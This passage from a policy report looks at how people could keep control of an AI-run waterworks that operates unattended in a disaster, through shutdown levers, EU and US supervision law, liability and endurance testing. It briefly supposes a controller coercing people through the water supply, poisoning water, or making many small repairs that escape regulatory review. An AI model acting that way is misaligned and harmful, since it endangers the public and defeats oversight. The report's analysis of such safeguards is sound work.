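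Withholding a part is also another way of shutting the plant down. If the water pumps depend on the plant, the people who hold the part face the same choice as the engineers with the switch, and they will probably hand it over. They might do so even for a controller they distrusted, if their own families were thirsty. The coercion Cotra describes could work this way without any threats.

It would be better to withhold something that only the robots and the AI controller need, such as chips. Cutting off the supply would then have the same effect as the third level of stop, in which a fixed program keeps the water running without repairs. In a disaster that kept everyone away, the plant would reach the same state once its stored chips ran out, and the water would then run only until the pumps failed.

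Planners could also reserve some tasks for people, such as rebuilding one pump in ten or approving every new gauge. This would maintain people's skills and preserve some of their control. How much these tasks reduce the plant's endurance depends on how many people they need at once. If five trained people each have a 70% chance of being reachable, as the keyholders did, a task that any one of them can do will almost never have to wait, but one that needs four will be short of people 47% of the time. In a plant meant for use in a pandemic, planners should therefore reserve only tasks that one person can do alone and that can wait until that person has recovered.

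## Legal duties to supervise

The law already reserves some tasks for people, so planners aren't entirely free to choose which ones to automate. In the European Union, for example, certain robots will soon have to stop working if nobody can supervise them. The laws closest to covering a self-sufficient plant deal with machinery, AI systems, nuclear reactors and private spaceflight, and their drafters mostly assumed that someone could reach the machine.

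### Robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its strictest rule on supervision concerns autonomous mobile machinery, such as a repair robot that drives around a waterworks without constant human control. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", meaning remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives alerts. The supervisor may use the device only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see where the machine is working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

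It is unclear whether the function counts as active when the link is down. The strict reading, that a robot must then stop, fits the text better, because an active function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine, which is impossible over a dead link. A looser reading is that "non permanent" surveillance allows for gaps, so a robot may carry on as long as its own equipment is ready to send alerts. Most of the safety requirements apply only if the hazard they address exists, so manufacturers can also argue that robots in a fenced plant need not stop when nobody is inside to be run over, but that argument fails once a technician may enter.

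The rule for remote-controlled mobile machines is clearer. They must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time, so they need a command-loss timer that always stops the machine. This suits a digger whose driver has lost contact, but not the only robot that can replace a pump seal. The regulation mainly protects people near a machine, and its rules on lost signals make no provision for people who depend on what the machine supplies.

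The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes those that keep learning. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in the assessment. The manufacturer must also assess any hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale.

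These duties govern how the machine is designed. A port that accepts signed corrections would probably satisfy the rule on correction, even if nobody could reach the plant to use it for a year.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output and stop the system in a safe state. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

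These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act relates to the Machinery Regulation. Originally, an AI system serving as a safety component in a machine would have had to comply with both. Since 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act has no longer applied directly to such systems. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those of Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26. Robots may therefore need a design that allows oversight, while neither law requires their owners to appoint someone trained to provide it.

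A waterworks could come under both laws, because the AI Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act applies in full to these components from December 2027. A controller that sets the chlorine dose would probably qualify. The Omnibus states that automation alone is not a safety function, but a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health.

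A high-risk AI system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Reactors without an operator on site

US rules for existing power reactors require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) has been considering how to regulate microreactors that would run autonomously or be operated remotely. A staff planning document, which isn't an official position, describes an autonomous plant as one that can generally run and perform its safety functions without a human operator. It would do so even with little or no communication, and would compensate for failures without outside help. In remote operation, people still receive information and send commands, but from another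 location.

In May 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published draft rules called part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). These reactors would produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and the draft lists disaster relief among their possible uses. According to the NRC's summary, applicants could propose off-site or autonomous operation, with different staffing and qualifications. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

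Section headings in a Federal Register correction (2026) separate the licensing of operators at "operator-dependent facilities" from the training and examination programmes that "generally licensed reactor operators" would have. The NRC had asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*), so much was still undecided.

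A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version of part 57. The rule was apparently still a draft in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalised under that order. Developers can also apply under part 53, which the NRC approved in March 2026 for any type of reactor.

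Part 57 would let applicants analyse the worst imaginable accident instead of a wide range of possible ones. This suits an unattended plant, because if even the worst accident is tolerable, safety doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds. Regulators could analyse a waterworks the same way, but they would have to count a loss of water supply as an accident and consider how the controller could cause harm while every machine works properly.

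### "Continuing supervision" in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Article VI requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The treaty doesn't define supervision, so it is unclear whether a company could leave a lunar factory unattended for months.

One reading is that the state must be able to monitor the factory and intervene at any time. The word "continuing" supports this, since it would add little if a licence were enough. But this reading would rule out private missions to Mars with today's communications, because the Sun comes between Earth and Mars about every two years, and NASA then stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for around two weeks.

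On another reading, the state supervises the company through licences, reports and inspections. As long as the company answers to the state, it breaks no rule if a factory stops communicating. This approach is much easier to administer, but it does little for safety in an emergency, because withdrawing the licence doesn't stop a factory that can't receive orders.

A compromise is to make the required level of supervision depend on risk. The state could approve in advance what the factory may do during a gap in contact and how long the gap may last, and check the records afterwards. A plant that only makes oxygen might be allowed a year without contact, while one that builds copies of itself might have to stop copying within a day of losing contact. This seems the most practical reading of the duty for distant machines, but each state would decide for itself how long a gap is acceptable, and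 a state that wants to attract space companies has a reason to be lenient.

All three readings depend on the state still existing. The treaty does not name a successor to supervise a factory if a war on Earth destroys the government that licensed it.

### The region's plant under these laws

In a hypothetical case, the region is in the EU and its site enters service in 2029, when all the European rules above should apply. Six months later, a pandemic empties the control room, the link fails, and nobody reaches the site for 15 months.

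| Legal duty | Problem at the isolated plant |
|---|---|
| Robots may work only while their supervisory function is active | On the strict reading, all the repair robots must stop at once |
| Trained people must oversee a high-risk AI system | The owner has appointed them, but they can't reach the controller |
| The provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | The provider may not know about it, and the regulator's office may be empty |
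| Software-based safety systems must keep records of their decisions for a year | By the time people arrive, the first three months of records may be gone |
| A manufacturer must assess the risks of new machinery and declare that it complies | Nobody is there to check or sign for a pump that the robots have built |

The rule meant to keep people safe from robots could do the most harm. The pumps could legally keep running because they don't move around, but without robots to repair them, they might fail before anyone arrived, cutting off people's water.

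The rules on new machinery rest on the assumption that a person or company makes every machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who builds machinery for their own use counts as its manufacturer. The plant's owner would therefore be legally responsible for every machine the robots built, including those the owner had never seen.

Repairs can fall entirely outside the rules. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it makes the machine more dangerous, and it requires new guards or certain other protective measures. A controller could make 50 small repairs that did not individually meet this definition but together left the plant much less safe than when the regulator approved it.

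### Emergency exemptions and liability

Existing emergency exemptions mostly relax rules other than the duty to supervise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) added emergency procedures to the Machinery Regulation, which apply from 29 May 2026. They let a member state approve essential machinery before an independent body has assessed it, but only after the EU has activated a formal emergency mode and listed that type of machinery as relevant to the crisis, and the Commission has adopted a further legal act. The machinery must still meet every safety requirement, including the one on supervision.

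The AI Act has a similar exemption. Authorities may allow a high-risk system into service before its assessment is complete, for example to protect lives or key infrastructure. In urgent cases, civil protection authorities may start using it and apply for permission afterwards. Neither exemption removes the duty to design a system that people can oversee.

US nuclear rules let a plant depart from its licence if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. At a plant without people, nobody could give that approval, so the law would have to specify which duties lapse when contact ends.

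Liability is also difficult to apply. If the controller poisons the water after running unattended for ten months, its owner can argue that nobody could have intervened. A court would probably look at the decision to leave the plant unattended and at how well the owner had prepared it. The manufacturer could be liable too. A new EU directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof that they were negligent, and courts may take into account a product's ability to keep learning. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery makers to reduce their liability by assessing risks against the latest science and technology while official standards are missing.

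A 1972 convention makes the state that launches a space object pay for damage the object causes on Earth regardless of fault, but for damage elsewhere only if the state was at fault. A second factory built from lunar soil was never launched, so it is uncertain whether the convention covers it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would still make the state responsible, because it applies to the company's activities, whatever equipment the company uses.

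Even clear liability may not make an owner careful enough. If a plant has a 1% chance of causing €500 million of harm, the expected harm is €5 million. An owner with only €50 million would expect to pay €0.5 million, so a safeguard that cost €1 million and removed the risk would not be worth buying for that owner. Many countries deal with this at nuclear plants by making the operator liable whatever the cause and requiring insurance. But after a catastrophe, there might be no insurer to pay or court to hear the claim, so checks before people leave are more useful than claims afterwards.

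### Approval before people leave

A regulator could require a separate permit to run a plant unattended. The EU's emergency authorisations are a good model, since each must have an end date and set out what happens to the machinery afterwards. The permit could state how long the plant may run alone, which activities it may continue and which changes it may make to itself.

The maximum period should depend on a *tested endurance period*, during which staff stay nearby but don't help. A single test is weak evidence, because a plant with only an even chance of running alone for 90 days would pass a 90-day test half the time. To be 95% confident that a plant has at least a 90% chance of passing, a regulator would need to see 29 successful runs in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. One plant would need about seven years to complete them. Ten identical plants could complete 30 runs in nine months,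 but these would not reveal faults that appear only with age, or faults shared by every plant that only a rare event such as a flood would trigger.

Inspectors could learn more from each test by causing faults on purpose. They might jam a valve, disconnect a safety sensor or hide a box of spare seals, then watch what the controller does. They should also cut the communications link without warning to see whether the plant follows its instructions for losing contact.

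The regulator should also require a rehearsed shutdown, in which the people who would give the order carry out every level of stop and then restart the plant from cold. The permit could lapse if the owner doesn't repeat the rehearsal every year.

Some permit conditions would cost little. The plant could keep its safety records until a person had reviewed them, rather than for only a year. The permit could also name a second regulator, in another region, to take over if the first stopped answering.

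Testing every site separately would be slow if a country needed hundreds of plants. The NRC faced a similar problem with mass-produced reactors. Its staff asked to approve standard operating programmes together with a reactor design, so that they would not have to reconsider them at each site (Gavrilas, 2025, *Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations*). The Commission agreed in November 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The same approach could work for waterworks, but a mistake in the shared programme would affect every plant. Each site should therefore still pass its own endurance test and shutdown rehearsal, because its spare parts, its water source and the people who hold its keys will differ from those at the first approved plant.
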